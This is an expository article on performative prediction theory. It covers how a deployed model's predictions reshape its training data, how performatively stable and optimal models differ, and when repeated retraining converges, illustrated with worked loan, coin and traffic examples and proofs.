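# Performative prediction and evolutionary stability: what retraining converges to when a model changes its own data

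## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes what they predict. Banks score loan applicants, navigation services estimate journey times and hospitals flag patients at risk. People act on these predictions, which changes the data used to train the next version of the model, and deploying that version changes the data again. Researchers describe this loop mathematically to work out when it settles, and on what. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act when someone says them (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

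### Ordinary training, and what deployment does to it

Ordinary supervised learning starts from examples. Each example z pairs some features x (a borrower's income, say, and the number of credit lines she has open) with an outcome y (1 if she defaulted, 0 if she repaid). A model is a rule that turns x into a prediction of y, and a list of numbers θ, the model's parameters, settles which rule it is. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for each example. Under squared loss, a model that puts the chance of default at 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.09 if the borrower repays and 0.49 if she defaults. The average penalty over the whole population is the model's risk:

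$$\text{Risk}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\; \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here D is the probability distribution of the examples, and E is the average over D. Training searches for the θ with the lowest risk. In practice the trainer has only a sample from D, but most of the argument is easier to follow if we assume she knows the whole distribution.

Textbook theory assumes that using a model does not change the data distribution D. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, gives a simplified example of how a bank breaks this assumption. The bank's model rates an applicant as a high risk, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The prediction is therefore self-fulfilling. Suppose that 20 in every 100 applicants of some type would default at the ordinary rate and 25 at the higher one. If the bank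 charges them the higher rate, the next training set will record 25 defaults per 100. A model fitted to that data will score such applicants as riskier still, and the bank will charge them more.

Traffic forecasts, by contrast, can be self-defeating, becoming wrong because drivers act on them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation system finds that a small country road is faster and recommends it, but so many drivers take it that it jams.

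*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that medical predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. A model that forecasts which patients will soon return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps them out, which makes the forecast wrong. If a model forecasts death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death is then recorded as a correct prediction. In either case, accuracy measured after deployment is a poor guide to the quality of the forecast, because it also reflects the effect of acting on it.

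Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes the patients a hospital sees regardless of the software it uses. Performative prediction studies only the shift that deployment causes. Evolutionary biologists study a similar loop, in which a population changes the environment that then selects among its members.

### From economic forecasts to learned models

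Economists recognized this problem long before machine learning existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, begin their history of it with the 1928 thesis of Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory. Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome.

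The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank that fails in 1932 because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their savings. Merton contrasts this with astronomy: "Predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit." A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it does not come true, but Merton does not develop the idea. He also notes that the prophet will cite what happened as proof that he was right. A bank can make the same mistake if it checks its default predictions only against defaults under the interest rates it set.

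In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon, in one on election forecasts, answered Morgenstern. They asked whether a forecaster can publish a prediction that changes events and still comes true. If P is the published prediction and R(P) is the outcome that follows its publication, a correct public prediction satisfies R(P) = P. For example, a candidate's share of the vote might respond to the published forecast as R(P) = 0.42 + 0.2P, because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 50% would then lead to a vote share of 52%, while a forecast of 52.5% would come true.

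Such a point exists whenever R is continuous and both the prediction and the outcome lie between 0 and 1. The difference R(P) − P is then at least zero at P = 0 and at most zero at P = 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know R, and therefore how far the public will believe the announcement. For richer models of an economy, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

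Computer scientists also came to this loop by studying people who game a classifier. Research on strategic classification, mostly from the 2000s and 2010s, models applicants who learn which features a bank's software scores highly and change their own to match, for instance by closing a credit line. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this is harder to repair than the interest-rate effect, because a bank could at least make its predictions conditional on the rate it charges. Moritz Hardt co-wrote both *Strategic Classification* (2016) and the 2020 paper, which treats strategic behaviour as one special case. The drivers on the country road are another case, though they were not trying to manipulate anything.

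Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe at least three differences between the 2020 theory and the economics of the 1950s. First, the model makes a prediction for each individual rather than one central forecast of an aggregate such as a price. Second, people's features can change in response, as well as their outcomes. Third, the model comes from a limited family of rules, so it may be unable to predict exactly right for everyone. The trainer can then at best find the rule in the family with the lowest loss, which requires defining loss on data that change in response to the model.

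### The distribution map and two kinds of risk

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution D with a rule, D(·), which they call the distribution map. For every model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of examples that results when the operator deploys θ. The map does not specify why the data change, so it covers higher interest rates, gamed applications and crowded roads.

The basic theory makes the strong assumption that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. The environment therefore has no memory, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it as reacting to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. This is doubtful for a borrower whose credit record still shows a default from two models ago. Researchers have built versions of the theory with memory.

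Now that the data depend on the model, the average loss splits into two quantities. One is the performative risk, the average loss of a model on the data that the same model produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(z;\theta)$$

The other is the decoupled risk, which involves two models. The deployed model θ shapes the data, and the trainer scores a candidate model φ on that data.

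$$\text{DPR}(\theta, \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(z;\varphi)$$

The two risks are equal when the candidate is the deployed model, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). An operator who has deployed θ can collect data from D(θ) and estimate DPR(θ, φ) for any number of candidates φ without deploying them. She cannot estimate PR(φ) for a new φ this way, because it depends on data from D(φ), which nobody has seen yet.

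### Two ways to retrain

Full retraining is the obvious response to shifting data. The operator deploys a model, collects the data it produces, fits the best model to them, deploys that one, and repeats. If θₜ is the model in use in round t, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t), \qquad G(\theta) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \text{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)$$

where "arg min" means the φ at which the quantity is smallest. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. It gets around Palacio-Vera's complaint that the forecaster has to know R, because the operator needs no theory of how people respond. She deploys a model and looks at what comes back.

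Small-step retraining (repeated gradient descent in the 2020 paper) replaces the complete refit with a single adjustment per round. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, tells how steeply the loss rises as each parameter changes. The operator averages it over the current data and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

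The step size η controls how far she moves θ. If a step would take θ outside the permitted set, she uses the nearest permitted point instead. Each step takes less computation than a full refit. She takes the gradient only with respect to the θ inside the loss and holds the data fixed, although the step will change them.

### How strongly the data respond, and how curved the loss is

Whether these loops settle depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move when the model moves. To say how far apart two distributions are, Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, written W₁. Think of each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

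$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

with the ordinary straight-line distance between the parameters on the right. Suppose that under one model 200 of 1,000 borrowers default and under another 230 do, and that their features do not change. Then 3% of the heap has to travel from y = 0 to y = 1, a distance of 1, which makes W₁ equal to 0.03. If the parameters of the two models lie 0.1 apart, ε is at least 0.3. With ε = 0 the data ignore the model and ordinary supervised learning returns.

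Deploying a model can also change people's features. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants, each applicant wants a low risk score but incurs a penalty of (x′ − x)²/(2ε) for changing a feature from x to x′. The applicant's best choice is x′ = x − εθ, so replacing one model with another shifts every applicant's feature by −ε times the change in θ. The easier a feature is to change, the larger ε is.

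The other two numbers describe the loss. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient can change: if the parameters or the example move by some distance, the gradient moves by at most β times that distance. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in the parameters. Formally, for every example z and any two candidates φ and φ′,

$$\ell(z;\varphi) \ge \ell(z;\varphi') + \nabla \ell(z;\varphi')^{\top}(\varphi - \varphi') + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \varphi - \varphi' \rVert^2$$

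so the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. Take a model with a single parameter that predicts y as φx, under squared loss. Its curvature at an example is 2x². If x is 1 for everybody, γ is 2. If x is 0.1 for some borrowers and 3 for others, γ drops to 0.02 and β is at least 18. A small γ is bad news for retraining, because when the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a slight change in the data can shift that point a long way.

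### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin. The feature X is either +1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise, the model predicts 1/2 + θX, and the loss is squared. Here μ measures how well the feature predicts the outcome before anyone makes a forecast, and ε measures how strongly the forecast pushes the outcome in the forecast's direction. The sensitivity defined above equals ε, because changing θ by some amount changes the probability that Y = 1 by ε times that amount, and the outcomes 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart.

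Suppose the coin represents a loan, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, where X = +1 means the applicant has missed payments before and Y = 1 means the applicant defaults. If the bank scores everyone at 1/2 (θ = 0), 70% of applicants with X = +1 default, as do 30% of the others. A model fitted to those data has θ = 0.2 and matches both default rates exactly, but once the bank deploys it, the rates become 74% and 26%.

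To see what the refit returns, expand the loss. Y − 1/2 is always plus or minus 1/2, so its square is 1/4, and the average of X(Y − 1/2) on the data that θ produces is μ + εθ. Hence

$$\text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi) = \tfrac14 - 2\varphi(\mu + \varepsilon\theta) + \varphi^2$$

This parabola is lowest at φ = μ + εθ, which here is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Full retraining applies this rule repeatedly.

| Round | Deployed θ | Predicted default rate, X = +1 | Actual rate, X = +1 | Refitted model |
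|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.2496 |
| 3 | 0.2496 | 74.96% | 74.992% | 0.24992 |

Each round of retraining shrinks the distance between θ and 0.25 by a factor of five. At θ = 0.25, the bank predicts a 75% default rate, the actual rate is 75%, and refitting gives 0.25 again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that retraining leaves unchanged performatively stable. Such a model need not have the lowest performative risk.

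The two risks also differ in the first round. While θ = 0.2 is in use, its average loss is 0.194, and the candidate 0.24 has an average loss of 0.1924 on the same data. After the bank deploys 0.24, the candidate's loss falls to about 0.1886, because the default rates have moved further from one half and so are easier to predict. The trainer could not have calculated this last figure from the data she fitted.

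Retraining with small gradient steps converges to the same point more slowly. The curvature of this loss is 2, so γ = 2, and β is also 2. With a step size of 0.25, the parameter goes from 0.2 to 0.22, then to 0.232 and 0.2392. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, compared with 80% for a full refit.

A forecast becomes self-defeating if a high score leads to help instead of a high interest rate. With a coefficient of −0.2, full retraining from 0.2 gives 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664. Each retraining overshoots by less than the one before, and the values converge to one sixth.

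## Stable models and optimal models

The coin's model is performatively stable at θ = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues write the condition for a stable model, θ_PS, as

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \text{DPR}(\theta_{\text{PS}}, \varphi)$$

The same model stands on both sides of the equation. It shapes the data, and no candidate φ has a lower average loss on those data. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, is one with the lowest performative risk:

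$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{PR}(\theta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{DPR}(\theta, \theta)$$

Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the decoupled risk as a landscape over a square, with the deployed model along one side and the candidate along the other. An operator who has deployed θ can survey only the line where θ is fixed and φ varies, and her model is stable if the lowest point of that line is at φ = θ. The performative risk is the height along the diagonal of the square, and the optimal model is at the diagonal's lowest point. Neither property implies the other, because a point can be lowest on its line without being lowest on the diagonal, and vice versa. In general, only PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PS) holds for an optimal model θ_PO and a stable model θ_PS, which follows from the definition of θ_PO. If deployment doesn't change the data, all the lines are identical and the stable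 models are the optimal ones.

Stable and optimal models also differ in how easily an operator can check them. To test for stability, she collects data under the current model, refits, and sees whether the new model does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, since no other model does better on the data a stable model produces. The operator generally has no such test for optimality, because she has no data from the models she did not deploy.

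### The two models in the coin example

A refit of the coin's model returns μ + εθ. A stable model therefore satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25 when μ and ε are both 0.2. Setting φ = θ in the coin's decoupled risk gives the performative risk:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

The average loss is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 1/3. It is 0.1833 for this optimal model and 0.1875 for the stable one.

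The gap is small, but the two models make different predictions. The optimal model, with θ = 1/3, predicts that 83.3% of applicants with missed payments will default, and 76.7% do. For the other applicants it predicts 16.7%, and 23.3% default. The optimal model is therefore systematically wrong, yet its loss is lower than that of the stable model, which predicts both rates correctly. Exaggerated predictions lower the loss here because they push the actual default rates further from one half, which makes defaults easier to predict.

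"Optimal" refers only to the trainer's loss. Among applicants with missed payments, 76.7% default under the optimal model, compared with 75% under the stable one. In the self-defeating version, where a high score leads to help and the coefficient is −0.2, the stable model is 1/6 and the optimal one is 1/7. The optimal model then predicts that 64.3% of this group will default, but 67.1% do. Help moves the default rate towards one half, which makes defaults harder to predict. A bank that cares only about its prediction loss therefore does best to understate the risk and give less help.

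### The two parts of the slope

The parameter θ enters PR(θ) twice, once through the data and once through the loss, so the slope of PR has two parts:

$$\nabla \text{PR}(\theta) = \nabla_{\varphi}\, \text{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)\Big|_{\varphi=\theta} + \nabla_{\theta}\, \text{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)\Big|_{\varphi=\theta}$$

The first part is the change in loss when the candidate changes and the data stay fixed. It equals the average of ∇ℓ over the current data, so the operator can estimate it from data she has already collected. The second part is the change in loss when the candidate stays fixed and the data respond to a new deployment. To estimate it, she has to know how the data respond.

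Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the slope in this way and note that small-step retraining uses only the first part. Full retraining also ignores the second part, because each refit solves for the model where the first part is zero on the current data. Away from the edge of the permitted set, retraining can therefore settle only where the first part is zero, whereas at the optimal model the two parts must sum to zero.

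In the coin example, the first part is 2θ − 2(μ + εθ) and the second is −2εθ. At θ = 0.25, they are 0 and −0.1. The loss would still fall if the bank raised θ a little, but refitting would not reveal this. At θ = 1/3, the parts are 0.133 and −0.133.

The second part is sometimes simple. In the previous section's simulation, each loan applicant shifts a feature by −ε times the change in θ, so the second part is −ε times the average slope of the loss in that feature. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) bases an algorithm on this kind of shift and labels the two parts "non performative" and "performative".

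Ignoring the second part of the slope can lead to a point far from the optimum. Izzo and colleagues take the loss ℓ(z; θ) = zθ and data with mean a₁θ + a₀, so that PR(θ) = a₁θ² + a₀θ. The optimum is at −a₀/(2a₁), while the first part of the slope vanishes at −a₀/a₁, twice as far from zero. For example, let θ be a price, suppose that 100 − 10θ people buy at that price, and let the loss be minus the revenue. Revenue is highest at a price of 5, when 50 people buy. A shopkeeper who takes the number of buyers as fixed will conclude that a higher price earns more as long as anyone buys. She stops at 10, where nobody buys, because with zero buyers she expects no price to earn anything.

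Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same split for a jump of any size. If an operator replaces θ with φ, the new performative risk is

$$\text{PR}(\varphi) = \text{DPR}(\theta, \varphi) + \big[\text{PR}(\varphi) - \text{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)\big]$$

They call lowering the first term "learning" and lowering the bracket "steering", which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the bank switches from the stable coin model to the optimal one. The new model fits the old data worse, so the loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The default rates then respond, and the loss falls to 0.1833. The switch therefore raises the loss by 0.0069 through learning and lowers it by 0.0111 through steering.

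### Who moves first

Stable and optimal models correspond to two standard solutions of a game in which the learner picks a model and the environment determines the data. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, match stable models with Nash equilibria and optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria.

Stable models are the Nash equilibria of a game between the learner and the environment, if we treat D(θ) as the environment's best reply to the model θ. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The learner's best reply to D(θ) is the model refit on D(θ). So θ and D(θ) are best replies to each other exactly when refitting gives θ again, which is the definition of stability.

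In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, anticipating how the follower will respond after observing it. A learner who leads will choose θ_PO. She does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, because she could commit to θ_PS and get the data it induces.

Leading works only if the leader sticks to her choice. Suppose the bank has deployed the optimal coin model, θ = 1/3, and collected its data. Refitting on those data gives θ = 0.267 and lowers the average loss on them from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Once the bank deploys the refit, the default rates shift back and the loss rises to 0.186. Further retraining brings θ down to 0.25. A bank that retrains on a schedule will therefore move away from the optimum even if it starts there.

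The game can be taken more literally in some cases than in others. In strategic classification, applicants do choose their features to serve their own ends, and Perdomo and colleagues note that the Stackelberg equilibrium of that literature is the performative optimum. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) also has an explicit second player. An optimiser minimises its objective while meeting a requirement with a set probability, and an agent responds with the action that suits it best, which determines the probabilities. The game's Nash equilibria are the paper's performative solutions. By contrast, a borrower who defaults because her interest rate went up is not playing a best response. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) accordingly makes the Stackelberg reading conditional on treating D(θ) as a best response under "some unspecified utility function", which the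 definitions of θ_PS and θ_PO do not require.

### How far apart they can lie

Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the two. Let L_z be the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. Then for every stable model and every optimal one,

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{PO}} - \theta_{\text{PS}} \rVert \le \frac{2 L_z\, \varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The proof compares how much fit the learner loses by leaving the stable model with how much she can gain from the data's response. We write d for the distance between θ_PS and θ_PO.

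θ_PS has the lowest loss of all candidates on the data it produces. The loss has curvature at least γ, so the loss of θ_PO on that data is higher by at least γd²/2, where d is the distance between θ_PS and θ_PO.

Deploying θ_PO then shifts the data by at most εd, by the definition of sensitivity. The loss of θ_PO therefore changes by at most L_zεd, which is the most the learner can gain from the shift.

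The performative risk of θ_PO is no higher than that of θ_PS, so the reduction in loss from the shift in the data must be at least as large as the increase from changing the model. This requires γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ. The increase grows at least with the square of d, while the reduction grows at most in proportion to d, so moving further than this from θ_PS would raise the performative risk.

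For the coin, γ is 2, ε is 0.2 and the permitted models run from 0 to 1, so L_z is 2. The bound is then 0.4, and the actual distance is 0.083. Perdomo and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the excess loss. If the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit of the parameters, PR(θ_PS) exceeds PR(θ_PO) by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ. For the coin, L_θ is 3, so this bound is 1.36. The actual excess is 0.004, and a bank that scored everybody at one half would have a loss of only 0.25. Both bounds can therefore be very loose even in a mild case.

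The bound is more useful for judging roughly how far the stable model can be from the optimal one. If the data respond weakly and the loss is strongly curved, the stable model is a fair substitute for the optimal one. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues based on credit data, in which applicants could adjust two features, full retraining ended close to the optimum when ε was small. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, γ is zero and the bound is infinite. For that case they add a small quadratic penalty to the loss to supply the missing curvature. The stable model of the penalised problem then has a performative risk within a constant multiple of √ε/(1 − ε) of the lowest possible, provided that ε is below 1 and no two permitted models are more than a distance of 1 apart.

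### A stable model that is the worst available

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The data consist of a single point, z = εθ, which follows the deployed model. The loss is

$$\ell(z;\varphi) = -\beta\, \varphi^{\top} z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \varphi \rVert^2$$

It rewards a candidate for pointing the same way as the data and penalises it for being large. Its curvature is γ everywhere. On the data that θ produces, the best candidate is (εβ/γ)θ. If ε is below γ/β, each refit shrinks the model by the same factor, and full retraining converges to zero, the only stable model. The performative risk is

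$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \big(\tfrac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta\big)\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

If ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the performative risk has its unique maximum at zero. If ε is also below γ/β, retraining converges to zero, which is therefore the worst possible model.

In this example, β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, the permitted models range from −1 to 1, and the starting model, θ = 1, is optimal. Losses can be negative, and lower is still better.

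| Round | Deployed θ | Its loss | Refitted model | Refit's loss on the current data | Refit's loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.300 | 0.8 | −0.320 | −0.192 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.192 | 0.64 | −0.205 | −0.123 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.123 | 0.512 | −0.131 | −0.079 |

In every round, retraining slightly improves the model's loss on the trainer's current data but makes the deployed loss worse. The slope of the deployed loss has two parts. The first is (γ − εβ)θ, here 0.2θ, so retraining moves the model towards zero. The second is −εβθ, or −0.8θ. The whole slope is therefore −0.6θ, so the deployed loss rises as the model moves towards zero.

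The distance bound still holds in this example, but it excludes no permitted model once ε exceeds γ/(2β). If R is the size of the largest permitted model, L_z is βR and the bound is 2εβR/γ. Above that threshold the bound is larger than R, and every permitted model already lies within R of the stable model at zero. In the numerical case the bound is 1.6, and the optimal models, 1 and −1, are at a distance of 1. The gap in risk between the stable and the optimal model is (εβ − γ/2)R², which grows without limit as R increases.

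Perdomo and colleagues had already come across the threshold γ/(2β) in a variant of the coin example where β/γ is 1, which puts the threshold at one half. The performative risk there has a factor 1 − 2ε, which turns negative once ε passes one half, even though the loss is strongly convex and ε is below γ/β. The 2 appears because the data's response enters both terms of the risk's derivative.

The construction is artificial and does not show how often deployed systems fall in the bad range. Measuring that would require a record of how real data respond to many different models, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected one. Experiments in the field simulate the responses, sometimes on top of real data. The case for treating stable models as nearly optimal therefore rests on the bound and on simulations, and the bound is informative only when L_zε/γ is small compared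 with the size of the model space.

### When no stable model exists

Some problems have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with squared loss and a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. For the crowd leaving the concert, θ could be the forecast chance of a jam on the country road. If θ is below one half, everybody takes the road and it jams. Otherwise, everybody stays away and the road is clear. Full retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A stable forecast would have to equal the outcome it causes, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

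The optimal forecast is exactly one half, which keeps the road clear and gives a loss of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues state that an optimum always exists if infinite parameter values are allowed, but this too depends on the data not jumping as the forecast changes. If the drivers' threshold is 0.6 instead, the loss approaches 0.16 as the forecast rises towards 0.6, but is 0.36 at 0.6, so no forecast is optimal.

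The example has no stable model because two nearly identical forecasts can produce opposite outcomes, which cannot happen if the map is ε-sensitive for any finite ε. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large, the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and the model space is closed and bounded. Their proof extends the reasoning of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon about public forecasts. It assigns to each θ the set of best refits on D(θ). Continuity and boundedness ensure that this set is never empty and does not shift abruptly as θ changes, and convexity ensures that it has no gaps. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some θ belongs to its own set. The theorem does not provide a way to find that θ or guarantee that it is the only one. The convergence proof in the next section does both when feedback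 is weak.

If the loss is not convex, a stable model may not exist, even when the data respond only weakly to the deployed model. Suppose models range from −1 to 1, deploying θ produces data at z = θ/10, and model φ has loss (φ² − 1)² + zφ. The first term is lowest at both −1 and 1, and the second makes −1 the best refit when θ is positive and 1 the best refit when θ is negative. When θ = 0, −1 and 1 are equally good and both are better than 0. No model is its own best refit, so none is stable.

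Whether a stable model exists can also depend on whether forecasts are bounded. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + θ when the forecast is θ, the loss is squared error, and any real number is allowed. Retraining changes the forecast to 1 + θ, but the outcome also rises by 1, so the forecast is always 1 too low. Perdomo and colleagues use this case to show that a stable point can be missing even when the loss is strongly convex. Every forecast has a loss of exactly 1, so all are optimal but none is stable. If forecasts may not exceed 10, then 10 is stable, because the outcome is 11 and 10 is the closest allowed forecast.

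## Why retraining converges when the feedback is weak

Whether full retraining settles depends on the ratio εβ/γ, which combines the sensitivity of the data with the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss. The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues compares the refits that follow two different deployments, θ and θ′:

$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

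If the ratio is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Then there is exactly one stable model, and full retraining approaches it from every starting point.

### The proof

Suppose a model has one parameter and the loop is run twice, once from θ and once from θ′. Let g be the refit on D(θ) and g′ the refit on D(θ′), and suppose that neither lies at the edge of the permitted set. Write s_θ(φ) for the slope of DPR(θ, φ) with respect to the candidate φ. Each refit minimizes its own loss curve, so s_θ(g) = 0 and s_θ′(g′) = 0. The proof gives lower and upper bounds on the size of s_θ(g′), the slope of θ's curve at the other run's refit.

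The lower bound comes from strong convexity. The loss has curvature at least γ on every example, so the average loss does too, and s_θ changes by at least γ per unit change in φ. Since s_θ is zero at g, its size at g′ is at least γ|g − g′|.

The upper bound comes from the data. s_θ(g′) is the average of ∇ℓ(z; g′) over D(θ), and s_θ′(g′) is the average of the same gradient over D(θ′), which is zero. The candidate is g′ in both, so only the data differ. Now turn one heap of data into the other. Moving an example by some distance changes its gradient by at most β times that distance, and the total work is at most ε|θ − θ′|. The two averages therefore differ by at most εβ|θ − θ′|. Together,

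$$\gamma\,|g - g'| \;\le\; |s_\theta(g')| \;\le\; \varepsilon\beta\,|\theta - \theta'|$$

and dividing by γ gives the theorem.

In the coin example, β = γ = 2 and ε = 0.2. Deploying θ = 0.2 and θ = 1 gives refits of 0.24 and 0.4. On the data from θ = 0.2, the slope at 0.4 is 0.32. Both outer terms of the inequality also equal 0.32, so the refits are as far apart as the theorem allows.

With several parameters, the same argument works along the straight line from g′ to g. If a refit is at the edge of the permitted set, the loss may have a nonzero slope there, but only because it would keep falling outside the set. Moving from g′ towards any permitted model cannot lower the loss on D(θ′) at first, so the inequality still holds.

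The theorem implies convergence when the ratio, r, is below 1. Each refit then moves the model at most r times as far as the previous refit did. If the first move has length 1, the moves add up to at most 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), so the models approach a limit. Retraining leaves that limit unchanged, so it is stable. No other model can be stable, because a round of retraining would have to bring the two stable models closer together while leaving both unchanged. This is the argument behind the Banach fixed-point theorem.

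### How many rounds it takes

After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most rᵗ times its initial value. Reducing it to a fraction q of that value takes at most log(1/q)/log(1/r) rounds, rounded up.

| Ratio εβ/γ | Rounds to reach 1% of the initial distance | Rounds to reach one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 270 |

A bank that retrains monthly would need seven months at a ratio of 0.5 and seven and a half years at 0.95. This assumes that the data respond in the same way throughout, which is doubtful over seven and a half years.

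A ratio r near 1 also makes it harder to tell when retraining has finished, because the distance left to the stable model can be as much as r/(1 − r) times the distance the model moved in the last refit. When r is 0.5, the distance left is at most the length of that last move. When r is 0.95, it can be 19 times as long, so a model that barely changes between refits may still be far from the stable one.

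This rate is the best possible without further assumptions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem that meets every condition of the theorem but where the distance shrinks no faster than rᵗ, up to a constant factor.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Suppose the loss is linear, ℓ = βyφ, the models range from −1 to 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ, with εβ > 0. A candidate φ then has an average loss of εβθφ, which is a straight line in φ. If the bank deploys 1, the line slopes upwards, so the best candidate is −1. Once it deploys −1, the line slopes downwards, so the best candidate is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

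Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that weak feedback alone does not guarantee that retraining converges. With ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the outcome only moves between 0.001 and −0.001, and no two candidates differ in loss by more than 0.002. The refit still jumps from one end of the range to the other, because the loss is a straight line and its lowest point is at an end, however slight the slope. The model 0 is stable, but starting from 0.01 leads to −1 and then to 1. If the trainer adds a penalty of (γ/2)φ², the refit becomes −(εβ/γ)θ, and retraining converges to 0 when εβ/γ is below 1.

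Retraining can also fail to converge when the loss isn't smooth. Another of their examples has the loss C·max(−1, yφ) + (γ/2)(φ − 1)², again with y = εθ. Its curvature is at least γ, but its slope jumps where yφ = −1. Take ε = 0.01 and C so large that the trainer's priority is to get the max down to −1. If the deployed model is 2, then y = 0.02, and she needs φ to be −50 or less. The penalty is smallest at the allowed value closest to 1, so she chooses −50. Deploying −50 gives y = −0.5, which requires φ to be at least 2, and she chooses 2. The model alternates between 2 and −50.

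The remaining condition is that the ratio is below 1, and the next section describes what can happen otherwise.

Perdomo and colleagues call strong convexity "necessary" for convergence, meaning that without it no guarantee covers every problem. Retraining can still converge on particular problems that lack it. If the outcome in the linear example were 1 + 0.5θ, it would be positive for every permitted model, so the best candidate would always be −1 and retraining would converge in one round.

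### Taking small steps

Small-step retraining also depends on the balance between curvature and data shift. Suppose the deployed model is at a distance d from the stable one. On the data the stable model produces, the gradient would pull the deployed model back with a strength of at least γd. Retraining instead uses the data the deployed model produces, which changes the gradient by at most εβd. The net pull toward the stable model is therefore at least (γ − εβ)d, which is positive whenever εβ/γ is below 1. Retraining then converges if the steps are small enough not to overshoot.

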